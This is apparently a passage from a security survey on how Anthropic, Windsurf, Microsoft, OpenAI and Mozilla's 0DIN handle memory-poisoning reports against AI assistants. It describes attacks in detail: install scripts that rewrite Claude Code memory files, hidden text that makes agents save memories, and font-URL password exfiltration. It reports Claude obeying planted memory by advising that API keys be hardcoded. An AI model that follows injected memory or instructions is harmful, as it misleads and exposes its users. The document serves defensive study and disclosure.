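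The March closure is harder to interpret. It may have been a considered decision that a false memory is not a security matter, or a repeat of the October mistake. Rehberger does not report asking Anthropic to reconsider, and does not say whether an Anthropic employee or someone at HackerOne made the decision. The published version of his attack planted only harmless facts, so the triager may have closed the report because of its low impact rather than the type of flaw. Planting a medical condition, or a standing instruction that got past the tool's rules, would have been a better test. None of these reports combined a memory write with a leak, so they do not show how Anthropic would classify the combination.

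Anthropic's engineers take memory injection more seriously than the March label suggests. Their May post lists "persistent memory poisoning" among the growing risks to agents and compares it to how intruders keep access to a computer after breaking in. The warning also covers memory files on a user's own machine, where Anthropic gives more weight to the user's decision to trust a folder. The post describes memory poisoning in security terms, but bounty rules published the same month do not mention memory.

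The engineers expect classifiers will need to check what an agent loads at the start of a session. This check could catch a planted command however it got into memory, even if it was saved months earlier. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences miss many false facts, and this check probably would too.

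## Anthropic and Claude Code: memory files and the trusted user

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its memory in files on the user's computer. In 2026, Cisco researchers showed that a software package could rewrite these files once the user agreed to install it, after which Claude Code gave insecure advice. Anthropic considered the user's account on the machine trusted and held that users must check what they install, but it still reduced the files' influence. Rehberger had earlier reported planting a lasting instruction in Windsurf, another coding assistant, using only text.

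### A memory that any program can edit

ChatGPT, Gemini and the Claude chat assistant store memories on their companies' servers. An outsider can reach them only through the service, for example by misleading the model or, as LayerX reported, forging a request. The company controls those routes and can add a check to any of them.

Claude Code runs on the user's computer, where it reads files, runs commands and edits code. It saves the user's preferences, the structure of a project and past decisions in text files named MEMORY.md. A developer can read and correct these files in any text editor. But a desktop operating system generally gives every program a user starts access to that user's files. An installer or a stray script can therefore rewrite MEMORY.md, and Claude Code has no simple way to tell whether the user made the change.

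In the version that Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, which also holds Anthropic's instructions to the model. Any program the user ran could therefore put text where the model gives it the most weight.

### What the package changed

Cisco's attack starts when a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to set it up. Claude notices that the project needs packages from npm, the usual source of JavaScript software, and offers to install them. The user confirms that they trust the project and approves the installation. npm lets a package run a script of its own while it installs, and Cisco's script made three changes outside the project:

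- It overwrote the memory file of every project on the computer.
- It added a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically, to the user's global settings. This one ran before every prompt and could add text to what the model read.
- It edited the user's command-line settings so that automatic memory came back on whenever Claude Code started, even if the user had disabled it.

In this attack, an ordinary program wrote the file, so the model did not need to save anything, unlike in the attacks on chat assistants. Claude suggested the installation beforehand and followed the altered memory afterwards.

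The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every response with a set phrase, and Claude obeyed it on every prompt. They then planted bad security practices and asked where to store an API key, a secret that gives a program access to an outside service. Claude recommended putting the key directly in a source file that the developer would share along with the rest of the code, which would expose the key to everyone who could read the code. It also advised against the usual safer methods, offered to create the insecure files and gave no warning.

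The set phrase does not quite confirm Cisco's conclusion that Claude Code treats memory as a system-level instruction, because an assistant would probably follow a harmless formatting preference wherever it found one. The hook could also have supplied text, and Cisco does not say whether it was active during the test. The exchange about the API key is better evidence, since Claude gave advice it would normally argue against, but Cisco published an example without a success rate.

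### Anthropic's reply and version 2.1.50

Cisco's report reached Anthropic's Application Security team, whose job is to repair software, whereas Rehberger's report about planting memories in the Claude chat assistant had ended up in a mailbox for model-safety issues. Cisco does not mention a formal label, a severity or a payment, but it summarises two positions that Anthropic took.

Anthropic initially treated the user on the machine as fully trusted. It intentionally allows users, and by extension scripts running as the user, to change settings and memories. It also held that the attack requires the user to work with an untrusted project, and that users are ultimately responsible for vetting any packages they bring in.

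Neither position obliged Anthropic to change anything. It nevertheless took user memories out of the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a member of the Cisco team called this "the right fix for the path we found". (OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks.)

After the change, a memory should have less power to override Anthropic's instructions, because it sits outside the system prompt, which models commonly give priority. But a script can still write to the file. Cisco says only that the change significantly reduces the problem, and it has not published a repeat of the API key test on the new version.

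Giving memory files less authority probably helps more against planted commands than against planted false facts. For example, an attacker could write in a memory file that a project's build system can only read keys from a source file. Claude might believe this without giving it any special authority, because a real project could have this limitation and nothing in the system prompt would contradict it. The hook was also a separate route into the model's context, and Cisco does not mention any change to it.

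Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, also recommended in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that companies record where each memory came from, give memories expiry dates and quarantine corrupted ones quickly. A record of origin would be very useful on a company's server, but it's less reliable on a personal computer, where a script with the user's rights could falsify the record along with the memory.

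### How far the trusted-user argument goes

Anthropic's first position is strong for the attack that Cisco demonstrated. Cisco acknowledges that installation scripts are a well-known way to attack developers. A script that can rewrite MEMORY.md can usually also steal passwords, insert flaws into the source code or install spyware, and none of that requires an AI assistant. Cisco's script also changed the command-line settings to alter what happened when the user typed the command for Claude Code. It could have started a different program instead, and Anthropic can't defend against that from inside Claude Code.

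The argument about vetting is weaker, because Claude proposed the installation. A developer who asks an assistant to set up a project has delegated some of the work of examining it, and may take the offer to install packages as a sign that they are fine. Claude Code users also approve nearly all prompts, so an approval often involves little checking. In research presented at several conferences in 2025, Rehberger complained more broadly that current practice normalises insecure AI design while shifting responsibility to end users. Still, the project needed packages, and a developer working without Claude would quite likely have typed the same command.

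The effect also lasts longer than the user would expect. They approved an installation for one project, but the altered advice appeared in all their projects and survived a reboot. Deleting the project would not restore the overwritten memories. Ordinary malware can persist like this too, so persistence alone doesn't make Anthropic responsible. But a planted memory may be harder to find, because someone cleaning up an infected computer would look for an unfamiliar program and could easily overlook a few plausible sentences about where the team keeps its keys.

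Anthropic cannot control which programs write to a user's files, but it decides how much weight Claude gives to what those files contain. The trusted-user argument is a good reason not to treat the write as a vulnerability in Claude Code, but not a good reason to put a file that any script can edit into the system prompt. Anthropic seems to have recognized this distinction in version 2.1.50.

### Before and after the user agrees

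Other reports about Claude Code suggest that Anthropic pays close attention to whether the user consented before the harm occurred. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* examined settings, including hooks, that come with a downloaded project. According to Forkast, one flaw sent the user's Anthropic API key to an attacker before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project. Another let a project's hooks run commands. Both have CVE identifiers, and Anthropic patched them.

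A leak that Rehberger found in 2025 fits the same pattern. Claude Code required approval for most commands, but Willison explains that it pre-approved a few for looking up internet addresses, which an attacker could use to send data out. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists this leak with a CVE identifier too, so it was handled as a security vulnerability even though it relied on the model's susceptibility to prompt injection.

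Anthropic responded differently when the user had already agreed. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how a project could make Claude Code start MCP servers (add-on programs that give an assistant more tools) as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. Anthropic acknowledged that this was by design. In a related case from April 2026, OX Security found that attackers could abuse the MCP settings of several coding assistants. PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)* reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVE identifiers for their tools because changing the relevant files required explicit user permission. Windsurf required no permission, and its maker patched it.

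Consent is a reasonable test only if the user has a real chance to refuse. Adversa AI found that the trust prompt defaulted to "yes" in all four assistants it tested. When Claude Code runs automatically on a build server, no prompt appears, so an attack hidden in a proposed code change needs no human action.

Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports a weakness in six coding assistants, including Claude Code and Windsurf, that could let a malicious project make the approval prompt misrepresent what the assistant was about to do. The project could do this with a symbolic link, a file name that silently leads to a different file. Cisco's attack did not use such a trick. The user approved exactly the command that Claude ran, but couldn't see what the package would do once the command started.

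### Windsurf, where text wrote the memory

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent called Cascade. According to Windsurf's documentation, Cascade automatically saves information it identifies as useful as memories. It stores them on the user's computer, so a script could tamper with them much as Cisco's script did with Claude Code's.

In August 2025, Rehberger published an attack on Windsurf that needed no script. He called it SpAIware, the name he had given his earlier attack on ChatGPT. According to Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, hostile text could make Cascade call its memory tool, which runs without approval whatever the user's settings for automatic execution. The planted memory then kept leaking data in later sessions. One familiar way to send the data out was through images, which Windsurf displayed from any web address.

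The trusted-user argument does not cover this attack. The attacker had no code running as the user, and the user had not approved an installation. Windsurf's own tool made the change because the model had read hostile content. Although the memory was a local file, the attack is closer to what Rehberger reported in ChatGPT in 2024 than to what Cisco reported in Claude Code. A confirmation step would have given the user a chance to stop this attack, but it would not stop an installed program from editing the files.

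Rehberger had reported his Windsurf findings in May 2025. According to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration*, he sent that companion report on May 30 and Windsurf acknowledged it a few days later, but he heard nothing about its status before he published. After his Windsurf posts began to appear in August, the company's chief executive contacted him to say that it was working on fixes and improvements for his reports. Rehberger mentions no label or severity, so Windsurf apparently neither accepted nor rejected the finding before it became public.

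Windsurf was slow with other researchers too. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes a leak triggered by instructions in a filename. Tenable reported it on July 15, 2025. In August Windsurf said that the bug was in its queue, and in September that it was still considering a solution and that existing protections helped. Tenable published in October, with no fix available. The main protection was a dialog asking whether the user trusted the folder. Refusing turned off the AI features, and Tenable pointed out that this left the user without an assistant. HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025) describes another leak. The security company received no response about it between August and October. The delay over Rehberger's report is therefore weak evidence of how seriously Windsurf took memory in particular.

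Willison, writing before the Windsurf posts appeared, thought that fixing most of the unfixed flaws in Rehberger's August series would make the tools much less useful. That reasoning fits some of Windsurf's problems, such as its unrestricted access to the web, but it fits memory less well, because having to confirm a memory would inconvenience a programmer very little.

Google paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's code and released its own editor, Antigravity, in November 2025. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five problems in the editor. Several are flaws that Rehberger had reported to Windsurf in May, including two ways to leak data. The memory write is not among the five, so it is unclear whether Antigravity inherited that flaw too. Google published a list of known issues and said it was working on fixes.

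There is no public record that Windsurf fixed the memory write. Adversa AI's profile of the product, which includes flaws from 2026, still describes the memory tool as running without approval. Cognition, which bought Windsurf in July 2025, renamed the editor Devin Desktop in June 2026 and gave it a new default agent. According to memU's *Windsurf IDE Is Now Devin Desktop*, that agent does not keep the memories Cascade had saved, and users have to move them over themselves. Some planted entries may have disappeared in the switch, unless users copied them over with the rest.

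## Microsoft: a severity table and memory poisoning as a named threat

Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses to rate flaws in its AI products, so a researcher can estimate how it would treat a planted memory. The criteria clearly cover a memory that leaks data, but it is debatable whether they cover one that only misleads its user. Microsoft has acted on both kinds. It reported fixing memory writes in two versions of Copilot in December 2025, and in August 2026 it gave a CVE identifier to an attack chain that included a memory write. It also describes memory poisoning as a security threat, though it leaves much of the investigation to its customers.

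### The severity table

The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) receives reports about the company's products and uses the table as a guideline for rating them. In the current version, Microsoft puts prompt injection under "inference manipulation", which covers ways to manipulate a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. The rating depends on what the attacker gains:

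- A flaw is Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction from the user.
- It is Important if the same attack needs some interaction, such as a click.
- A flaw that only lets an attacker influence the model's output receives neither rating.

MSRC also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit. It assesses reports of harmful content, such as hate speech or false claims about elections, separately. It classifies these reports as in scope or out of scope and gives them no severity rating.

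Microsoft used a different test when it introduced the table in 2023. According to Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, a flaw was more severe if other users saw the manipulated response, or if the response fed into decisions that affected them. A planted memory meets that test because the victim sees the altered answers. The post also said that injecting irrelevant information was not a vulnerability, but injecting a command that made the model do a completely different task was. That rule might have excluded a false age, though not a memory that made the assistant refuse every request.

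### One false memory, rated twice

Suppose a shared document makes Copilot save the claim that the user's employer has approved a supplier. Copilot then favours that supplier whenever the user asks about purchases, but no data leaves the account.

Under the current table, the rating depends on whether saving the entry was a privileged action on the user's behalf. It arguably was, since only the user should be able to change what Copilot remembers about them, and the attacker used that ability. The flaw would then be Important, because the user had to open the document and ask about it. A triager could reply that saving a preference is a routine feature that needs no special permission, so the attacker only influenced the output. The table does not define a privileged action, so both readings are possible.

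The content rules would be a poor fit because their closest category, information integrity, concerns content meant to deceive or to manipulate public understanding, and this entry targets one person. Tampering may be a better fit. In a 2023 post, Microsoft explained that its older categories still apply to AI systems and gave direct modification of a model's stored weights as an example of tampering. Altering a memory also changes stored data, and it affects many later requests, whereas inference manipulation concerns individual ones.

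If the planted entry also makes Copilot send the user's passwords to an outside server, the attacker is stealing another user's data. The flaw is then at least Important, regardless of what counts as privileged. It is Critical if the attack requires no user interaction, but people can disagree about whether it does. In one of Rehberger's attacks on Copilot in Microsoft Word, the victim only opened a shared document and typed a greeting. Rehberger regarded this as zero-click because people normally use Copilot that way, but a stricter reader could count the greeting as interaction.

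### What the bounty pays for

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers a standing bounty for the consumer version of Copilot. Under its 2026 rules, a report of inference manipulation can earn up to $8,000 if Critical, $4,000 if Important, $1,000 if Moderate and nothing if Low. Information disclosure pays more, up to $12,000 for a Critical flaw, and a report that fits several categories receives the highest award. As with Google's rewards, researchers can earn more by showing what else a planted memory can do.

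At the end of 2024, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for Critical inference manipulation and nothing for Moderate flaws. In February 2025 it began paying for Moderate reports, initially up to $5,000 (Microsoft, *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI Bounty Program*, 2025). The top award has since fallen sharply, but a report of a false memory rated below Important may now earn a payment.

Several exclusions could still apply. The 2024 rules excluded injections whose output only the attacker saw, or that fed into decisions affecting only the attacker. This removed the many reports in which someone makes their own chatbot say something odd. The 2026 rules exclude injections with no "security impact on users other than the attacker". A memory planted in someone else's account would not fall under the older exclusion, but under the newer one the researcher also has to show that it affects the victim's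 security.

Both versions exclude "patterns or categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". The rules do not list these patterns, so a researcher cannot tell beforehand whether memory injection is one of them. It is a plausible candidate, since Microsoft has gone on to build many general protections around memory. The exclusion is reasonable where one redesign will resolve dozens of similar reports, but a valid finding may earn nothing because the company already knew about the general problem.

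The 2026 rules also exclude content issues, attacks that need extensive or unlikely user actions, and denial of service. The denial-of-service exclusion would probably have covered Rehberger's 2024 demonstration that a planted memory could make ChatGPT refuse all requests. These exclusions concern payment, however. Microsoft reviews each submission individually and may still fix a flaw that earns no award.

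Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, had its own bounty in February and March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. It had similar exclusions and paid nothing for Moderate flaws. Outside such events, researchers can rely on a December 2025 change that put all of Microsoft's online services in scope by default (Microsoft, 2025).

### Rehberger's five tickets

Rehberger sent Microsoft five reports about the two Copilots in late 2025, and Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes the results. Microsoft 365 Copilot had gained a memory feature that was on by default. A hostile document could make it save false facts about the user, save a standing preference for answers in Mandarin, or delete existing memories. The only sign to the user was a small "Memory updated" notice. The consumer version also saved false facts from an uploaded file.

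Rehberger then added a way to leak the user's passwords. Copilot could display a web page inside the chat. It removed ordinary images from the page but still loaded fonts from outside sites. He used delayed tool invocation to plant a memory that made Copilot put any password the user later mentioned into the address of a font. When the user's browser requested the font, it sent the password to Rehberger's server.

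Microsoft reported the memory writes as fixed in December 2025 and the font leak as fixed on March 5, 2026. In 2024, OpenAI had fixed its leak but left the memory write open. Rehberger's timeline for the Microsoft leak lists a bounty awarded on December 17, but he does not say whether the memory writes earned a separate one. He suspects that Microsoft fixed the memory writes by training the model and blocking hostile incoming content, which would be less dependable than a confirmation step. He again recommends asking the user before saving a memory, unless their original message clearly requested it.

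The reports led to CVE-2026-24299. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), Microsoft rated it Critical and described it as information disclosure, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. That description covers the font leak but not the false memories, although Rehberger had sent Microsoft the combined attack in November.

### Did a memory write get a CVE?

Three other Copilot flaws from 2026 help answer this question. The security company Varonis found two of them. In the first, SearchLeak, clicking a link made Microsoft 365 Copilot search the victim's email or files. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the attack also exploited a timing flaw in how Copilot displayed HTML, and used Bing's servers to get around the browser's restrictions on outside content. The chain, tracked as CVE-2026-42824,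 stole data but involved no reported memory write.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a later attack chain against the consumer version of Copilot. One flaw let a link run the attacker's prompt as soon as the page loaded, and another sent data from the victim's connected accounts to the attacker. A third let hidden text on a web page make Copilot save a memory when the user asked for a summary. Varonis used such a memory to make Copilot describe a known vulnerability as harmless. United Nations University links CoSnitch to CVE-2026-24301, and Microsoft credits a Varonis researcher in its advisory.

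The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-42895, is labelled tampering. Microsoft (2026) scored it as a serious loss of integrity with no loss of confidentiality.

| CVE | Published | Microsoft's label | CVSS score | Confidentiality impact | Integrity impact | Memory write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-24299 | March 2026 | Information disclosure | 5.3 | High | None | Reported alongside the leak |
| 2026-42824 (SearchLeak) | June 2026 | Information disclosure | 6.5 | High | None | None reported |
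| 2026-42895 | June 2026 | Tampering | 6.5 | None | High | Not stated |
| 2026-24301 (CoSnitch) | August 2026 | Information disclosure | 8.8 | High | High | Part of the chain |

No public CVE appears to cover a memory write alone. CoSnitch is the closest known case, but Microsoft labeled it only as disclosure. The high integrity score may reflect the memory write, or just the attacker's ability to run any prompt. Microsoft also scored the availability impact as high, though Varonis describes nothing that would take Copilot down, so the scores may not be very precise.

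The tampering flaw still matters for integrity-only reports, because Microsoft was evidently willing to treat a flaw in Copilot as a serious vulnerability when no data leaked. The flaw harmed only integrity, but it has the same score and Critical rating as SearchLeak, which harmed only confidentiality. Microsoft does not say what an attacker could alter, which might have been a document or an email.

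Microsoft rated all four flaws Critical, although it scored each as needing some user interaction. SearchLeak began with a click, so it should have been Important under the severity table. Microsoft may have used its separate classification for online services, which the bounty rules also cite, or applied its AI guidelines loosely. Either way, it rated these reports more severely than the published table indicated.

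Microsoft has also given CVE identifiers to flaws in a hosted service, a practice that OpenAI's policy generally rules out. In *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft explains that customers have nothing to install and that it published the record for transparency.

A vulnerability with a CVE can still take months to fix. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, the same month Microsoft marked the uploaded-file route in consumer Copilot as fixed. The patches for CoSnitch arrived on August 18, 2026, about eight months after the report.

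### When ordinary businesses do it

Microsoft's February 2026 study of promotional prompts is the best evidence of how often people try to plant memories outside research tests. Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic and found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to save whole passages of marketing copy to memory.

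The method costs little because free tools generate the summary buttons that carry the prompts. One seller promoted it as a growth hack for search rankings in language models. A company that would never send a customer malware might regard this as ordinary marketing, so there are many more possible attackers than criminals.

This weakens the case for treating memory injection in general as unlikely, though Google gave its low rating to a narrower attack. A summary button needs only a click from someone who already wants a summary, and it works the same way for every visitor. A reviewer rating one researcher's document has no reason to consider that marketing departments might use the technique.

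But the study does not show how often the attempts succeeded. Microsoft noted that results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are invented. And because the team looked at links in email, its count is weak evidence of how common the buttons are on the web as a whole.

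The study is also hard to reconcile with the severity table. Microsoft warns that a single planted recommendation can have severe consequences, but the table rates results like a biased recommendation without data theft as neither Critical nor Important.

Microsoft matches the technique to an entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE maintains. The entry, *Memory* (AML.T0080.000), describes an adversary manipulating a language model's memory so that the changes persist in future chats. The planted memory may contain instructions to leak private conversations, or may serve a hidden agenda such as manipulating the user. *Memory* is part of a broader technique, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which also covers planting instructions earlier in the same conversation.

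ATLAS therefore lists planting a false memory as an attack even if no data leaks. Researchers can use its standard name for the attack in a report, but ATLAS catalogues what attackers do and does not rate individual flaws. Phishing, for example, is also a recognised attack technique, but a phishing email doesn't prove that the email program has a vulnerability.

### Checking intent and recording changes

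In June 2026, Microsoft published a post, based on MSRC cases from Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror, describing how it protects memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Classifiers inspect content for injected instructions and remove them before Copilot saves anything. Another check, Task Adherence, compares a tool call with what the user wanted. For example, saving a new fact about the user does not match a request to summarize a biography. Microsoft says Copilot is designed to run this check on every explicit memory write.

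Checking what the user wanted is the right approach, because the user never asked Copilot to save the false fact, even if it looks harmless. But the check can misjudge what the user wanted. Delayed tool invocation exploits that weakness, and SafeBreach got past a comparable defence in Gemini. The summary buttons may be even harder to catch, since the request to remember the company is part of the prompt that the user appears to have sent. Microsoft has not published success rates for the check.

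In its post, Microsoft also sets out principles for future work, including recording where each memory came from and using ordinary software outside the model to enforce limits. It says that prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary.

The other defence is an audit record. In April 2026 Rehberger found that Microsoft's documentation still said memory actions created no entries in Purview, the company's compliance product, and he called that indefensible for a feature that was on by default. By June, Microsoft 365 Copilot recorded memory updates in the customer's audit logs, where security staff could search for a field named MemoryUpdated. Microsoft aims to trace each memory from the content Copilot read to the answers the memory later influenced.

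Most memory updates will be legitimate, so the customer's staff still have to write alerts that pick out the suspicious ones, work out which document or link came before each change, ask the user whether they wanted it, and remove the entry if they didn't. Large security teams are used to this work, but a false preference for a supplier looks much like a real one, and the user may not remember what they asked for weeks ago.

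Microsoft's February post includes search queries for finding the promotional links. They search emails, Teams messages and recorded clicks for links to AI assistants with words such as "remember" or "trusted" in the prompt, and they cover at most the past 30 days. The click search works only for customers who have enabled Safe Links, a feature that checks links when people open them. A match means that a link arrived or that someone clicked it. The analyst has to check the assistant to find out whether a memory changed, and Copilot's audit record won't show this if the employee used ChatGPT or Claude.

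People who use the consumer version have no analyst. Microsoft advises them to check where a link leads before clicking, review what their assistant remembers and delete entries they do not recognise. Varonis doubts that most users ever look, and Microsoft says that people who suspect a problem may not know how to check for it.

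## OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

Microsoft rates prompt injection within its security process, whereas OpenAI opened a second bounty programme on March 25, 2026, for abuse and safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. A report like the one OpenAI closed in 2024 as a model-safety issue could now earn a reward, though OpenAI doesn't promise one. The rules clearly cover a planted memory that leaks data. They may cover one that biases ChatGPT's advice, depending on what OpenAI considers a harmful action, and they probably don't cover one that contains only a single false fact.

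### Two programmes for one report

OpenAI (2026) presents the Safety Bug Bounty as a complement to its security programme. The two teams sort incoming reports and may move them between programmes depending on "scope and ownership". OpenAI does not define these terms, but scope presumably means which programme's rules a report fits, and ownership means which team would have to fix the problem. A report of a planted memory could fit one programme but need a fix from the other team. The model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's document looks like a safety problem, but a confirmation step before saving is ordinary software. Moving reports between programmes should at least make it less likely that a valid report is rejected because the researcher chose the wrong one.

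The choice of programme also affects the reward. The safety programme pays up to $7,500 for severe and consistently reproducible problems that come with clear mitigations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, and the announced increase applied only to them. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). If OpenAI moves a report to the security side and rates it critical, the researcher could therefore earn at least four times the safety maximum.

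The safety programme's "Account and Platform Integrity" category concerns the signals OpenAI uses to detect automated accounts and enforce bans. It does not concern the accuracy of a user's stored data, so an altered memory does not fit there despite the category's name. Reports of ways to reach data or features beyond a user's permissions belong in the security programme.

### What the prompt-injection rule requires

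The most relevant rule covers attacker text that can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and trick it into taking a harmful action or leaking the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

Memory injection easily meets the condition that the text come from an attacker and affect a victim. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation probably also counts as involving an agent, though this is less clear. Saving a memory is an action that ChatGPT takes with a tool, and SecurityWeek lists connectors and other ChatGPT tools among the covered products when they act for the user or access data as the user. Because OpenAI's own examples are its Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, a careful researcher might still demonstrate the attack in Atlas to avoid a dispute.

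"Harmful action" is harder to interpret. OpenAI does not define it, but requires "plausible and material harm" for harmful actions outside its list. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* summarises the more detailed rules on Bugcrowd, which include agents that perform tool actions without the user's proper understanding or confirmation. This describes a memory write triggered by hidden text well. However, ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that every qualifying issue must also let an attacker cause material harm. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the Bugcrowd rules, as these sources report them, mention memory.

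Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are getting the model to use rude language or to give information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for more dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. The exclusion should not apply to memory injection, because the person who receives the altered answers did not write the attack.

A report that fits none of the listed categories may still qualify case by case if the flaw creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The 2023 rules excluded model-safety issues because they were not discrete bugs. The new clause requires the remedy to be discrete, but not the underlying weakness. For a planted memory, the remedy could be a confirmation step.

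Researchers would need to word such a recommendation carefully. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it cannot reward "requests for general product improvements". Asking for better memory controls sounds like one of these, while asking OpenAI to block a particular kind of memory save sounds like a bug fix.

### Three planted memories under the rule

Suppose a researcher finds three ways to attack someone who asks ChatGPT to summarise a shared document. Each works in most attempts and makes ChatGPT save something the user never asked it to save.

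In the simplest attack, ChatGPT saves a false age. The attacker's text has changed the user's data without permission, but it is hard to argue that a wrong age causes material harm. The case-by-case clause doesn't help much either, because although the remedy is clear, there is no direct path to harm. OpenAI would probably reject a report of this attack. A report of a false drug allergy would have a better chance, especially if the researcher showed ChatGPT advising against a medicine the user needed.

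In another attack, someone plants an entry in ChatGPT's memory with an instruction to favour a certain investment firm whenever the user asks about savings. The report qualifies if OpenAI regards the memory write itself as harmful because it lets an outsider influence future conversations. If OpenAI regards the write as harmless, the harm comes only when the user follows the advice, perhaps weeks later, and a triager could call the path to harm indirect and treat the advice as a content problem. Both readings fit the wording, although the Bugcrowd language about actions the user did not understand supports the researcher's case. The researcher could strengthen the report by showing an agent acting on the entry, for example by starting an application with the firm.

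If the planted entry makes ChatGPT send later conversations to an attacker's server, the report clearly qualifies, because the rule explicitly covers leaks of sensitive information. Finding an exfiltration channel that still works is difficult, since OpenAI now checks the addresses ChatGPT opens. OpenAI might also move the report to the security programme, where the reward could be higher. As in 2024, OpenAI might fix the leak but not the memory write.

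### Why half the time?

Requiring an attack to be reproducible helps exclude reports in which the memory may have been saved by chance. A fix for a reliable attack is also easier to test. An attack that works half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so five failures after a fix are good evidence that it worked. For an attack that works 10% of the time, a tester would need 33 failures in a row to be equally confident.

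Triagers also have many reports to review. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a May 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, cites HackerOne figures showing that prompt injection findings rose by 540% in 2025. A threshold makes researchers improve an unreliable attack before they submit it, as Rehberger did with his web attack on ChatGPT's memory.

But his experience also shows that a low success rate is weak evidence of low risk, because somebody else may improve the attack. An attacker who can reach many people also doesn't need a reliable attack. If 1,000 people encounter a hostile page and the attack works 10% of the time, about 100 of them become victims. The blog post gives the example of an agent that handles a million tool calls a day, where an 8% success rate would produce 80,000 unauthorised transfers. This exaggerates the danger because it assumes the attacker can reach every call, but the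 basic argument is sound.

The argument is stronger for memory than for most prompt injection because the attack only has to succeed once. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of saving an entry, a user who encounters the injected text seven times has a 52% chance of ending up with at least one planted memory.

The rule also doesn't specify which part of a memory attack must work half the time. Suppose ChatGPT saves the entry in 70% of attempts and then acts on it in 70% of later conversations. If each test includes one later conversation, the attack succeeds in 49% of tests, just under the threshold. If each test includes three, the entry takes effect at least once in about 68% of tests, assuming the outcomes are independent. The attack is the same in both cases, so OpenAI should specify how to measure its success rate.

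Small tests also make it uncertain whether an attack meets OpenAI's 50% threshold. Rehberger's puzzle attack on Claude succeeded in five of ten runs, which would have met the threshold exactly. But an attack that truly works 40% of the time would succeed at least five times in about 37% of ten-run tests, and one that truly works 50% of the time would succeed fewer than five times in about 38%.

The blog post recommends that researchers instead report the success rate over at least 20 attempts, along with the model version, its configuration and a log of at least one full success. The company could then pay according to how often the attack works and how much harm it does. This seems better for memory injection, although it would give triagers more work.

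OpenAI's threshold may be less strict than the announcement suggests. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes the Bugcrowd rules as also accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". The researcher has to show that the result was not a fluke. A leak that works 10% of the time might qualify under this exception, but getting ChatGPT to save a false preference 10% of the time probably would not.

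### Mozilla's category for unauthorised changes

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, pays for flaws in other companies' products and treats unauthorised changes to data as a category of their own. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists three kinds of violation in AI applications:

| Violation | What the attacker achieves | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The application discloses data it should not | $1,000 to $5,000 |
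| Write | The application adds, changes or deletes data without authorisation | $2,500 to $7,500 |
| Execute | The application runs commands or code without authorisation | $5,000 to $15,000 |

Under these rules, a researcher who plants a false age does not have to argue that it will cause financial loss or bad medical advice, because the unauthorised change is itself the violation, much as in the standard definition of integrity. 0DIN also pays more for write violations than for read violations, whereas Microsoft's Copilot bounty offers more for disclosing information than for manipulating a model's responses.

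A planted memory may still not qualify. 0DIN lists memory among the data an attacker might read, but its examples of data an attacker might change are files, database records, configuration and user content in other accounts. A memory entry probably counts as user content. But 0DIN also asks whether the attacker can achieve "arbitrary" reading, writing or execution, and a triager might object that a memory tool lets an attacker save only short notes.

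The programme covers Atlas, Windsurf and Microsoft's Copilot, but its list of applications does not include the ordinary ChatGPT or Claude assistants. It lists Gemini in Google Workspace but marks prompt injection there as not applicable. 0DIN does not control these products, so its payment for a report does not commit the product's maker to a fix.

### Few rewards and narrow rules

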